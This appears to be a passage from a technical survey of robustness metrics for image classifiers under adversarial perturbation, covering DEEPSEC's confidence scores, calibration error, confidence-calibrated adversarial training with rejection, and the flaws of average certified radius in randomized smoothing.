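Ling and colleagues don't respond to the critique in the README for their code. In its update note, they say only that they have restructured the code to make it more readable and adaptable. According to the *DEEPSEC* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code was last changed on 21 May 2019 and had 15 open issues as of August 2024.

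### Flaws in the scores and flaws in their use

Carlini's objections concern how DEEPSEC ran and summarised its tests, not how it defined ACAC, ACTC and NTE. Those scores would have the same problems even if the attacks were flawless.

| Problem | Source of the problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks built against an undefended network | Use | Attack each network directly |
| Faulty implementations | Use | Check results against established code |
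| No variance reported | Use | Repeat the runs and report the spread |
| Averages over attacks and types of limit | Use | Keep the worst result for each input under one stated limit |
| Averages over successful attacks only | Score | Report the failure rate as well, or average over all inputs |
| Dependence on the scale of the logits | Score | Fit a temperature for each network |
| NTE compares the top class with any other class | Score | Compare it with the true class |

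The two kinds of problem also interact. A weak attack may stop just after the prediction flips, which lowers ACAC. But it may also succeed only on the most vulnerable images, where confidence in the wrong class is high, and that raises ACAC. Without a stronger attack for comparison, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

### Adversarial confidence loss

A score proposed a year before DEEPSEC avoids two of these problems. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, wanted measures for safety-critical networks such as those in automated driving. Their adversarial confidence loss takes a fixed list of image alterations, which can range from simple rotations to attacks such as FGSM, and works as follows:

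1. Apply every alteration on the list to an input, within a set limit ε.
2. For each altered version, subtract the original probability of the true class from the new one.
3. Keep the most negative difference, which is the largest drop.
4. Average these values over all the inputs.

In symbols, with Tᵢ for the i-th alteration:

Adversarial confidence loss = (1/n) × Σ over x of min over i of [p(y | Tᵢ(x, ε)) − p(y | x)]

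Cheng and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, altered in three ways. FGSM caused the largest drop in the probability assigned to the car class, from 0.91 to 0.69, so the image contributes −0.22. No other class can have a probability above 0.31, so the network still classifies the image correctly, and it would not count as an error in robust accuracy.

The score averages over every input, so it doesn't depend on which attacks succeed. Like the estimate of robust loss, it takes the worst alteration for each input before averaging, so good results against some attacks can't offset a weakness against another.

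But the size of a drop in probability doesn't show whether the answer became wrong. With two classes, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 contributes −0.40 and leaves the answer correct, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 contributes −0.10 and makes it wrong. A network that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a perfect score of zero. Inputs that the network already misclassifies can also improve the average, because a true-class probability of 0.02 can't fall by more than 0.02. Reports of this score should therefore include clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

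The score also depends on the list of alterations. Adding one can only leave the score unchanged or make it worse, so any finite list gives an optimistic estimate. A single ε means something different for a rotation than for a change in pixel values, so each alteration needs its own stated limit. Cheng and colleagues reported no experiments comparing networks on this score.

### The scores in a later framework

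Liu and colleagues kept ACAC, ACTC, NTE and all five defence scores in a framework of 23 measures. They avoided the first of Carlini's objections by attacking each network directly, and reported accuracy under each attack separately instead of averaging. The table gives their results for a standard network and three adversarially trained ones on each dataset. The PGD attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. CCV and COS compare each adversarially trained network with the standard one.

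| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | CCV | COS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.4% | 0.0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 87.0% | 26.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 81.4% | 37.7% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.8% | 47.7% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| SVHN | Standard | 94.7% | 3.6% | – | – |
| SVHN | FGSM | 94.8% | 10.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SVHN | PGD | 92.7% | 44.9% | 11.9% | 5.0% |
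| SVHN | TRADES | 89.5% | 51.8% | 33.2% | 14.5% |

On both datasets, the networks that withstand PGD best have changed most in their confidence on clean images, so choosing the defence with the lowest CCV would mean choosing the least robust of the three. Three networks per dataset is a small sample, but the pattern fits the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that robust networks are less confident on clean images.

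One CIFAR-10 figure for TRADES is doubtful. A clean accuracy of 85.8% would give a CAV of −7.6 points, but Liu and colleagues report −13.6, which implies a clean accuracy of 79.8%. So the CCV and COS for TRADES may come from a different network than the accuracies.

Liu and colleagues present ACAC, ACTC and NTE only as plots, without numerical values. They conclude that networks trained on FGSM or PGD inputs are still vulnerable because, much like standard networks, they have high confidence in the wrong class and low confidence in the true one. The ACAC comparison has the selection problem. On CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded on every image with the standard network but on at most 62.3% with the PGD-trained one. If both had an ACAC of 0.95, the average over all inputs, counting failed attacks as zero, would be 0.95 for the standard network and no more than 0.59 for the PGD-trained one.

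The published formulas for these scores also contain apparent errors that anyone implementing them needs to correct. The ACAC formula uses the probability of the true class, but the text describes ACAC as confidence in the incorrect class. The NTE formula starts from the class predicted before the attack, but the text refers to the class predicted after it. The ACTC and NTE formulas also divide by n, which elsewhere stands for the size of the whole test set, so ACTC as written would avoid the selection problem.

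Carlini also criticized oversized perturbations, and the problem seems to recur in work by Liu and colleagues. They report that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks are vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, with accuracies of about 10% and 0% respectively on CIFAR-10. But for the standard network, the ℓ2 perturbations were on average half as large as the image, and the ℓ1 perturbations were slightly larger than the image. Structural similarity, which is 100% for identical images, was 28.3% for ℓ2 and 0.6% for ℓ1, compared with 92.8% for ℓ∞. Changes this large may destroy what the image shows, so these accuracies are weak evidence about robustness to small perturbations.

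It is unclear how widely current toolkits compute the DEEPSEC scores. The documentation for AdvSecureNet, an open-source toolkit for attacks and defences on image networks, lists accuracy, robustness, transferability and similarity as examples of its measures, but no confidence score. Rutkiewicz, Morgan and Rocki (2025) extended the toolkit.

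## Using confidence to reject attacked inputs

A network's confidence under attack matters most when the system using it can decline to answer. For example, a car that reads road signs could alert the driver when the network's confidence is low. An attacker would then have to make the network confident in a wrong answer.

*ATRO* (2020) adds a rejection option to adversarial training. For two classes, it assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct answer and c to a rejection. If the network's confidence p equals its actual chance of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so rejection has the lower penalty when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the system should reject anything below a confidence of 0.8. With c at one half or more, it should never reject, because with two classes the confidence can't fall below one half.

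### Expected calibration error

This rule needs a calibrated network, one that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a network is from this. It sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its mean confidence:

ECE = Σ over groups of (share of inputs in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

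Suppose a network classifies ten images, and an attack changes some answers but leaves the confidences as they were:

| Confidence | Images | Correct before attack | Gap before attack | Correct after attack | Gap after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.05 before the attack and 0.45 after it. With a penalty of 0.2 per rejection, the system answers the first group and rejects the second. Before the attack, its total penalty is 1.0, compared with 2.0 for answering everything. After the attack, its total penalty is 5.0, compared with 2.0 for rejecting all ten images.

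A low ECE doesn't make a network useful. The uniform guesser described earlier has an ECE of zero when its ten classes are equally common, because its accuracy and confidence are both 10%. ECE is also hard to interpret when an attack succeeds on almost every input. If every answer is wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence, so anything that lowers confidence, including a higher temperature, also lowers ECE.

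### Confidence in 71 pairs of networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 robust networks from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some of the robust networks were trained on extra data but none of the standard ones were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

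For each network, they plotted mean confidence in correct answers against mean confidence in wrong ones. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the standard networks were highly confident in both, while the robust networks were less confident in both. Under PGD, the standard networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their few correct ones, while the robust networks were still more confident in their correct answers. Under Square Attack, the robust networks' mean confidences barely changed, while the standard networks' varied widely.

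Two robust CIFAR-10 networks had unusually low confidence in all their answers. Their standard counterparts did too, so the cause was the architecture, not adversarial training. One architecture normalises its features and final weights, and the other combines three networks.

Mean confidence in wrong answers has the same selection problem as DEEPSEC's ACAC. A better guide for rejection is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. Grabinski and colleagues give these values for two of the CIFAR-10 architectures:

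| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Small ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training made confidence far more informative under PGD and slightly less informative on unaltered images. Changing how the small network downsamples images raised its AUC under PGD to 0.98, but results from a few networks are weak evidence that any one component helps.

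Standard networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of robust ones under Square Attack on the two CIFAR datasets. Grabinski and colleagues take this as a sign that robust networks overfit to the gradient attacks used in training, but their Square Attack may simply have been weak on these datasets. On ImageNet, the attack left a standard ResNet-50 with 11.48% accuracy and five robust networks with 42% to 61%.

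### Lower confidence or better calibration

Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 can't be an ordinary ECE, because most of the standard networks are about 95% accurate, and if their confidence in correct answers averages 0.95, their ECE can't exceed 0.10. The paper's general definition of ECE includes an exponent that can give more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the figure. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, standard networks have a slightly lower ECE than robust ones (0.22 against 0.23), but Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE isn't meaningful there because the standard networks get almost everything wrong.

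The figure of 0.19 is plausible, but it probably reflects too little confidence, consistent with what Salvatore and colleagues found. For example, a network with 85% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.65 has an ECE of at least 0.20. A temperature below 1 could reduce this gap.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeated the comparison with a pool of networks similar to the ImageNet ones and found a mean ECE of 0.27 for standard networks and 0.09 for robust ones. Across a diverse set of networks, however, it found that adversarial training makes calibration worse. The choice of standard networks may explain much of the difference. In a separate comparison in the paper, standard ResNets had a mean ECE of 0.04, less than half the value for the robust networks.

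Adversarial training consistently lowers confidence, but it doesn't reliably improve calibration. Lower confidence improves calibration in an overconfident network and worsens it in one that is already underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues also don't expect robust networks to be better calibrated in general.

Some newer work also treats underconfidence as a fault. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that exposes it. They train on the resulting images together with ordinary attacked images to try to correct both faults.

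### Training a network to be unsure under attack

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the true class full confidence everywhere within the perturbation budget. It doesn't cover larger perturbations, and the network often makes confident errors just outside the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed training the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. They hoped that if its confidence was low at the edge of the budget, it would stay low beyond it.

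Their method, CCAT, changes the target probabilities for attacked training images. For K classes, a true class y and a perturbation δ, the target for class k is

target(k) = λ · [1 if k = y, otherwise 0] + (1 − λ) / K

λ = [1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε)]^ρ

With no perturbation, λ is 1 and the true class has a target of 1. At the edge of the budget, λ is 0 and every class has the same target. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes λ fall steeply as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 0.64 at 5% of the budget, 0.41 at 10% and 0.10 at 50%. Half of each training batch is unaltered images with the usual targets. For the other half, an attack searches for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest probability.

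CCAT may also reduce clean accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this with two points of different classes that lie exactly ε apart, so an attacker can turn either into the other. Ordinary adversarial training then pushes the model towards full confidence in both classes at each point, so the model can at best predict the more common class for both. A model trained with CCAT can classify both correctly because CCAT trains it to be uncertain at the edge of the attack budget. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, clean error without rejection was 10.1% for CCAT, 16.6% for adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images, and 8.3% for standard training.

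### Confidence-thresholded robust error

A network that can reject inputs needs a threshold τ, which should not depend on the attack. Stutz and colleagues set it separately for each network so that 99% of the unaltered images the network classifies correctly are kept. They used the last 1,000 test images to set the threshold and the first 1,000 for the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.40 for CCAT, 0.35 for the adversarially trained network and 0.59 for the standard one. Separate thresholds also remove much of the effect of the logits' scale.

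They avoided AUC as the main measure because it includes thresholds that would reject many valid images. Their measure is the confidence-thresholded robust error:

Thresholded robust error = (inputs with an allowed perturbation that causes an error at confidence τ or above) / (inputs with an allowed perturbation at confidence τ or above)

The unaltered input counts as an allowed perturbation in both lines. Suppose a network rejects 4 of 100 images whatever the attacker does. The attacker can cause an error that the network accepts on 24 of the other 96 images. On another 60, the attacker can cause errors, but the network rejects all of them. The thresholded robust error is 24/96, or 25%, while the ordinary robust error is at least 84%. The two measures are equal when the threshold is zero.

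### Results inside and outside the training budget

Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT and the comparison network only on ℓ∞ perturbations, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They ran up to seven kinds of attack, with many restarts, and kept the most confident error for each image. The larger ℓ∞ budget in the table is 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. All values are thresholded robust errors. "AT" is ordinary adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images.

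| Attack | MNIST: AT | MNIST: CCAT | SVHN: AT | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: AT | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, training budget | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, larger budget | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0 | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
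| Worst of the last four rows for each image | 100.0% or nearly | 23.9% or less | 99.9% or nearly | 61.1% or less | 99.2% or nearly | 94.8% or less |

The figures used for the last row also cover an attack that changes only the border of the image, so they are upper limits for the four attacks listed.

Within the training budget, CCAT did better than ordinary adversarial training on SVHN and worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its advantage was outside that budget, where ordinary adversarial training failed almost completely against several attacks. But on CIFAR-10, CCAT also failed against the larger ℓ∞ budget, so an attacker who could choose among the unfamiliar attacks still succeeded on almost every image. When the larger ℓ∞ budget was excluded, the error rate against this attacker was 77.6% for CCAT and at least 93.5% for every other network compared.

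Rejection accounts for nearly all of CCAT's robustness on CIFAR-10. Without a threshold, PGD within the training budget caused an error on every image. For the adversarially trained network, rejection only reduced robust error from 62.7% to 61.7%, even with a stricter threshold that rejected 5% of the correctly classified clean images. This limits the practical value of the high AUCs that Grabinski and colleagues found.

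### Attacks that look for confident errors

An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of the true class, regardless of which other classes become more likely. Suppose a network rejects inputs when its confidence is below 0.40. One perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and the nine other classes 0.11 each. The loss is 4.6, but the network rejects the input because its confidence is only 0.11. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.30 and one wrong class 0.60. The loss is only 1.2, but the network accepts the input and misclassifies it. An attack on the loss would choose the first perturbation, so the thresholded error would not include the mistake caused by the second.

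To avoid this, Stutz and colleagues ran a version of PGD that maximises the highest probability of any wrong class. The table compares it with other attacks on CIFAR-10 within the training budget:

| Attack | CCAT: error without threshold | CCAT: thresholded error | AT: thresholded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the loss | 100.0% | 9.8% | 61.4% |
| PGD on wrong-class confidence | 95.0% | 63.0% | 60.9% |
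| Black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs | 96.4% | 49.3% | 56.9% |

Testing only with attacks that maximize the loss would have made CCAT appear far more robust than ordinary adversarial training. The choice of attack objective made almost no difference for the adversarially trained network.

CCAT is hard to attack well even with the right objective. On SVHN, PGD on wrong-class confidence gave a thresholded error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000 when it started from the unaltered image and kept only the steps that raised the objective. From a random start, it gave only 5.2% after 2,000 steps. The strongest single run reached 23.6%, while all attacks and restarts combined reached 39.1%. The corresponding figures for the adversarially trained network were 52.1% and 56.0%. The large gap for CCAT suggests that further attacks might find additional confident errors.

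An attacker can also target calibration. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes four forms of attack that maximise a chosen measure of miscalibration within a perturbation budget. Such an attack can do harm without changing any answer. If it lowers the confidence in a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.55, robust accuracy stays the same, but a system that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.6 will reject this one.

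*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines the certified calibration error as the highest ECE that an attacker can cause by changing each input by at most an ℓ2 distance R. ECE depends on how inputs are grouped by confidence, so limits on each input's confidence aren't enough to find this maximum. Suppose a network is right on one image, with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 under any allowed perturbation, and wrong on another, with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. Lowering the first confidence and raising the second as far as possible puts both images at 0.6, in one group with an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 0.1. If the first confidence is 0.7 instead, the images fall into separate groups with gaps of 0.3 and 0.6, and the ECE is 0.45. The paper estimates the maximum numerically, so its result is not a proven limit.

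*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, so the paper's results aren't comparable with expected calibration error (ECE).

### The cost of rejecting small perturbations

The thresholded robust error doesn't penalize a network for rejecting an attacked input, as long as it accepts the unaltered one. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that this ignores a real drawback of rejection. If a car's system rejects a speed-limit sign because of a tiny change, a person may have to step in even though the network could have read the sign correctly.

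Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For 75.50% of images, it classified the clean image correctly and either rejected the attacked versions or classified them correctly. Stutz and colleagues had found a thresholded error of 11.9% at this budget, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.1%. The measures differ because Chen and colleagues count a rejected clean image as a failure, but CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images, so stronger attacks or differences in training probably explain most of the remaining gap.

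More seriously, CCAT rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02 for 99.30% of the test images. This happens because CCAT trains the network to give such images a confidence below the rejection threshold. With the MNIST training budget of 0.3 and ρ = 10, the target for the true class at a distance of 0.02 is about 0.55, while the threshold that Stutz and colleagues used on MNIST was 0.85.

Chen and colleagues propose a curve that accounts for these rejections. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, a rejection within a distance of αε of the original input counts as an error, while a rejection between αε and ε does not. An accepted wrong answer always counts as an error. At α = 1 the curve gives the ordinary robust error, and at α = 0 the only rejection that counts as an error is that of an unaltered input. For CCAT on MNIST, accuracy falls from 75.50% at α = 0 to at most 0.70% at α = 0.05,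 where rejections within a distance of 0.02 count as errors.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a rejection rule that doesn't use confidence. It rejects an input if some perturbation within a distance of δε would change the network's prediction, where δ is now a fraction between 0 and 1. To cause an accepted error, an attacker must move the input at least δε past the decision boundary. To cause a rejection that counts as an error, the attacker must bring the input within δε of the boundary using a perturbation of at most αε. For two classes, they prove that the error at α is no higher than the original network's robust error at the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε.

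With a budget of 8/255 and both fractions set to one quarter, the error is at most the original network's robust error at 6/255. If every rejection counts as an error, the bound rises to the robust error at 10/255, which is worse than using the original network without rejection. On CIFAR-10, a defence that Chen and colleagues built on this idea reduced the total loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

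## Averages over perturbation size: distance, certified radius and hypervolume

Most of the measures described so far use a single perturbation budget. Others average over a range of budgets, so a network scores better the larger the perturbation an attacker needs to cause an error.

### The distance to the nearest error

For an input x with true class y, the minimum perturbation distance is

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

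The distance is zero if the network already misclassifies x. If the distance is greater than ε, no perturbation within a budget ε makes the network misclassify x. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε. Its curve against ε starts at the clean accuracy and never rises.

The area under this curve equals the mean distance:

∫ from 0 to ∞ of (robust accuracy at ε) dε = (1/n) × Σᵢ d(xᵢ)

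Each of the n inputs raises the curve by 1/n from ε = 0 up to its own distance, d(xᵢ). It therefore adds d(xᵢ)/n to the area under the curve, and the total area is the mean distance.

Suppose three inputs have distances of 0, 2/255 and 7/255, so the mean distance is 3/255. Robust accuracy is two thirds for budgets up to 2/255, one third from there to 7/255, and zero after that. The area under the robust accuracy curve is 2/3 × 2/255 + 1/3 × 5/255, which is also 3/255.

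The same curve also gives the median distance, which is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. Here the median is 2/255. If the third distance rose from 7/255 to 70/255, the median would stay the same, while the mean would rise from 3/255 to 24/255.

Researchers estimate the distance with an attack such as FAB, or by running PGD at growing budgets until the prediction changes. The measured distance and the area are both upper bounds, like measured robust accuracy. If the search stops at a maximum budget, that budget counts as the distance for any input whose prediction has not changed.

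### Curves that cross

When one network's curve lies above another's at every budget, it is more robust at every budget and also has the larger mean distance. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the whole curve for this reason, and Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, applied the idea to published networks. The table converts their error rates for five small CIFAR-10 networks into robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks:

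| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for two norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best of the five results at 1/255. At 8/255 it is the worst of the four robust methods, though only one point below the last row. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10.

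The area gives a single ranking, but it lets gains at some budgets offset losses at others. If we interpolate linearly between the three budgets in the table, the area from 1/255 to 8/255 is about 2.9/255 for KW, 2.2/255 for adversarial training and 1.8/255 for the last method. Adversarial training has a larger area than the last method, although it is slightly worse at 8/255.

Risse and colleagues also prove that the curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with no values in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is better at every budget on one list and the second is better at every budget on the other. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported only one budget.

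A curve can also show that training has fitted a network to one perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained at a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about that budget. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond the tested distance.

The mean distance has no natural upper limit on ε, so it can include changes large enough to turn an image into one of a different class. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in subsets of several datasets. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. No classifier can be robust on both images of such a pair at half that distance, because an attacker can turn either image into the one midway between them. For the closest pair of traffic signs, half the distance is about 9/255,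 barely above the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

### The certified radius

A certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably doesn't change, so it gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error, while an attack gives an upper bound. The most widely used way to obtain a certified radius for large networks is randomized smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019.

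Randomized smoothing turns a base network into a new classifier by majority vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, many times over, and predicts the class that the base network chooses most often. If the base network chooses the top class with probability p_A, and p_A is above one half, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

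Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of the input and note which class wins.
2. Draw N further copies, usually 100,000, and count how often the base network chooses that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula. Otherwise, abstain.

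This is expensive. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

The formula can also be too cautious. It assumes that a single rival class has all the remaining probability. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, also discuss the version that uses the runner-up's probability p_B:

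R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, this formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simpler one gives none. But it needs bounds on several probabilities at once. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes, which loosens the bounds when there are 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues group the less likely classes together to keep the bounds tighter. Two papers can report different certified radii for the same network because they used different formulas or confidence bounds.

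The radii are also measured in the ℓ2 norm, while most of the accuracies above are for ℓ∞ perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. An ℓ2 radius must be at least that large to guarantee robustness at that budget.

### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, introduced a training method that enlarges the certified radius directly. They found that certified accuracy made two networks hard to compare unless one was better at every radius, so they also reported the average certified radius (ACR):

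ACR = (1/n) × Σᵢ Rᵢ, with Rᵢ = 0 for a wrong answer

By the same argument as for the mean distance, ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The curves crossed in their own results. The table gives their CIFAR-10 figures at σ = 0.25 for MACER and for SmoothAdv, which trains on attacked noisy images:

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.00 | ACR |
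|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0% | 0.538 |
| MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0% | 0.556 |

The zeros at 1.00 come from the sampling procedure. Even if the base network chooses the same class for all N copies, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/N), about 0.99993 for the usual settings. The largest possible radius is therefore about 3.81σ, which at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, below 1.00.

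Many images are close to this cap. For MACER, the area between radii of 0 and 0.75 is roughly 0.48, which leaves about 0.076 between 0.75 and 0.95. Certified accuracy must therefore average about 37% over that range before dropping to zero. More samples would raise the cap and extend the curve, so ACR depends partly on how much computation the researcher uses.

### A constant classifier with a high score

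Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that ignores its input can reach any ACR, however large. Suppose the classifier always predicts the most common of K classes. It is right on at least 1/K of the inputs, and noise never changes its answer, so each of those inputs reaches the cap:

ACR ≥ (1/K) × σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

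As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit. To exceed a chosen value M, N must be larger than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The fraction is upside down in the published proof, but the argument still holds.)

On ten balanced classes with the usual settings, a constant classifier has a radius of 3.81σ on 10% of the inputs and zero on the rest. Its ACR is about 0.38σ, and its accuracy is 10%.

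ACR grows very slowly with N. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, raising this classifier's ACR from 0.38 to 0.5 takes about 24 million samples per input, and raising it to 1 takes about 10²⁴. On ten classes, the proof therefore shows a flaw in the definition more than a practical way to get a high score.

Raising σ increases the constant classifier's ACR with far less computation, because noise doesn't affect a constant answer. With σ = 2.25 and the usual 100,000 samples, its ACR would be about 0.86, higher than that of any CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues tested at noise levels up to 1. Researchers normally compare ACR at equal σ, which prevents this particular trick.

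The number of samples can also change the ranking. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier on two balanced classes with one whose base network gives the correct class on 90% of noisy copies of every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, their average certified radii are:

| Samples per input | Constant classifier | 90% on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
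| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The second classifier's majority vote is always right, while the constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs. Yet the constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 samples and again from 200 on. As the number of samples grows, its ACR keeps increasing past 1.28, the limit for the second classifier.

### Easy inputs count most

The shape of Φ⁻¹ gives great weight to inputs on which the base network is almost never wrong. Differentiating the radius shows how much it grows per unit of p_A:

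dR/dp_A = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))

where φ is the normal density. The result is about 2.5σ at a probability of 0.5, 6σ at 0.9, 38σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999. Near the cap it exceeds 3,500σ, more than a thousand times the value at 0.5.

In an example from Sun and colleagues with the usual number of samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising the true class's probability from 0 to 0.76 on another input adds about the same amount, although it also corrects a wrong prediction. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the radius is still zero.

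Existing training methods seem to follow this incentive. Sun and colleagues compared them with Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, these methods had higher certified accuracy than Gaussian training at large radii, but the base network was usually wrong under noise on more images. For CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the earlier methods, easy images had gradients more than four times as large as those of hard images at σ = 0.5, so they had more influence on training. With Gaussian training, the gradients of easy images were less than half as large as those of hard images.

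Sun and colleagues describe a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise some people. The average would hide these failures because the easy faces have such large radii.

### A leading score after discarding hard images

To test whether attention to easy images is enough for a high ACR, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, they discarded the training images that the network classified correctly on fewer than 40% or 50% of noisy copies, depending on σ.
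- They then sampled the remaining images more often the larger their estimated certified radius.
- They used an attack to turn harmless noise into noise of the same length that caused an error.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy at radius zero in brackets:

| σ | Training images kept | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 (81.3%) | 0.562 (76.3%) | 0.564 (76.6%) |
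| 0.5 | 80% | 0.562 (68.7%) | 0.757 (62.3%) | 0.760 (59.3%) |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.534 (51.5%) | 0.815 (43.2%) | 0.844 (42.0%) |

The new method had the highest ACR at every noise level, although it discarded up to 42% of the training images. Its lead was clear only at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25, it averaged 0.561 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.002, so it was effectively tied with CAT-RS. On ImageNet, it came close to the best earlier scores but didn't beat them.

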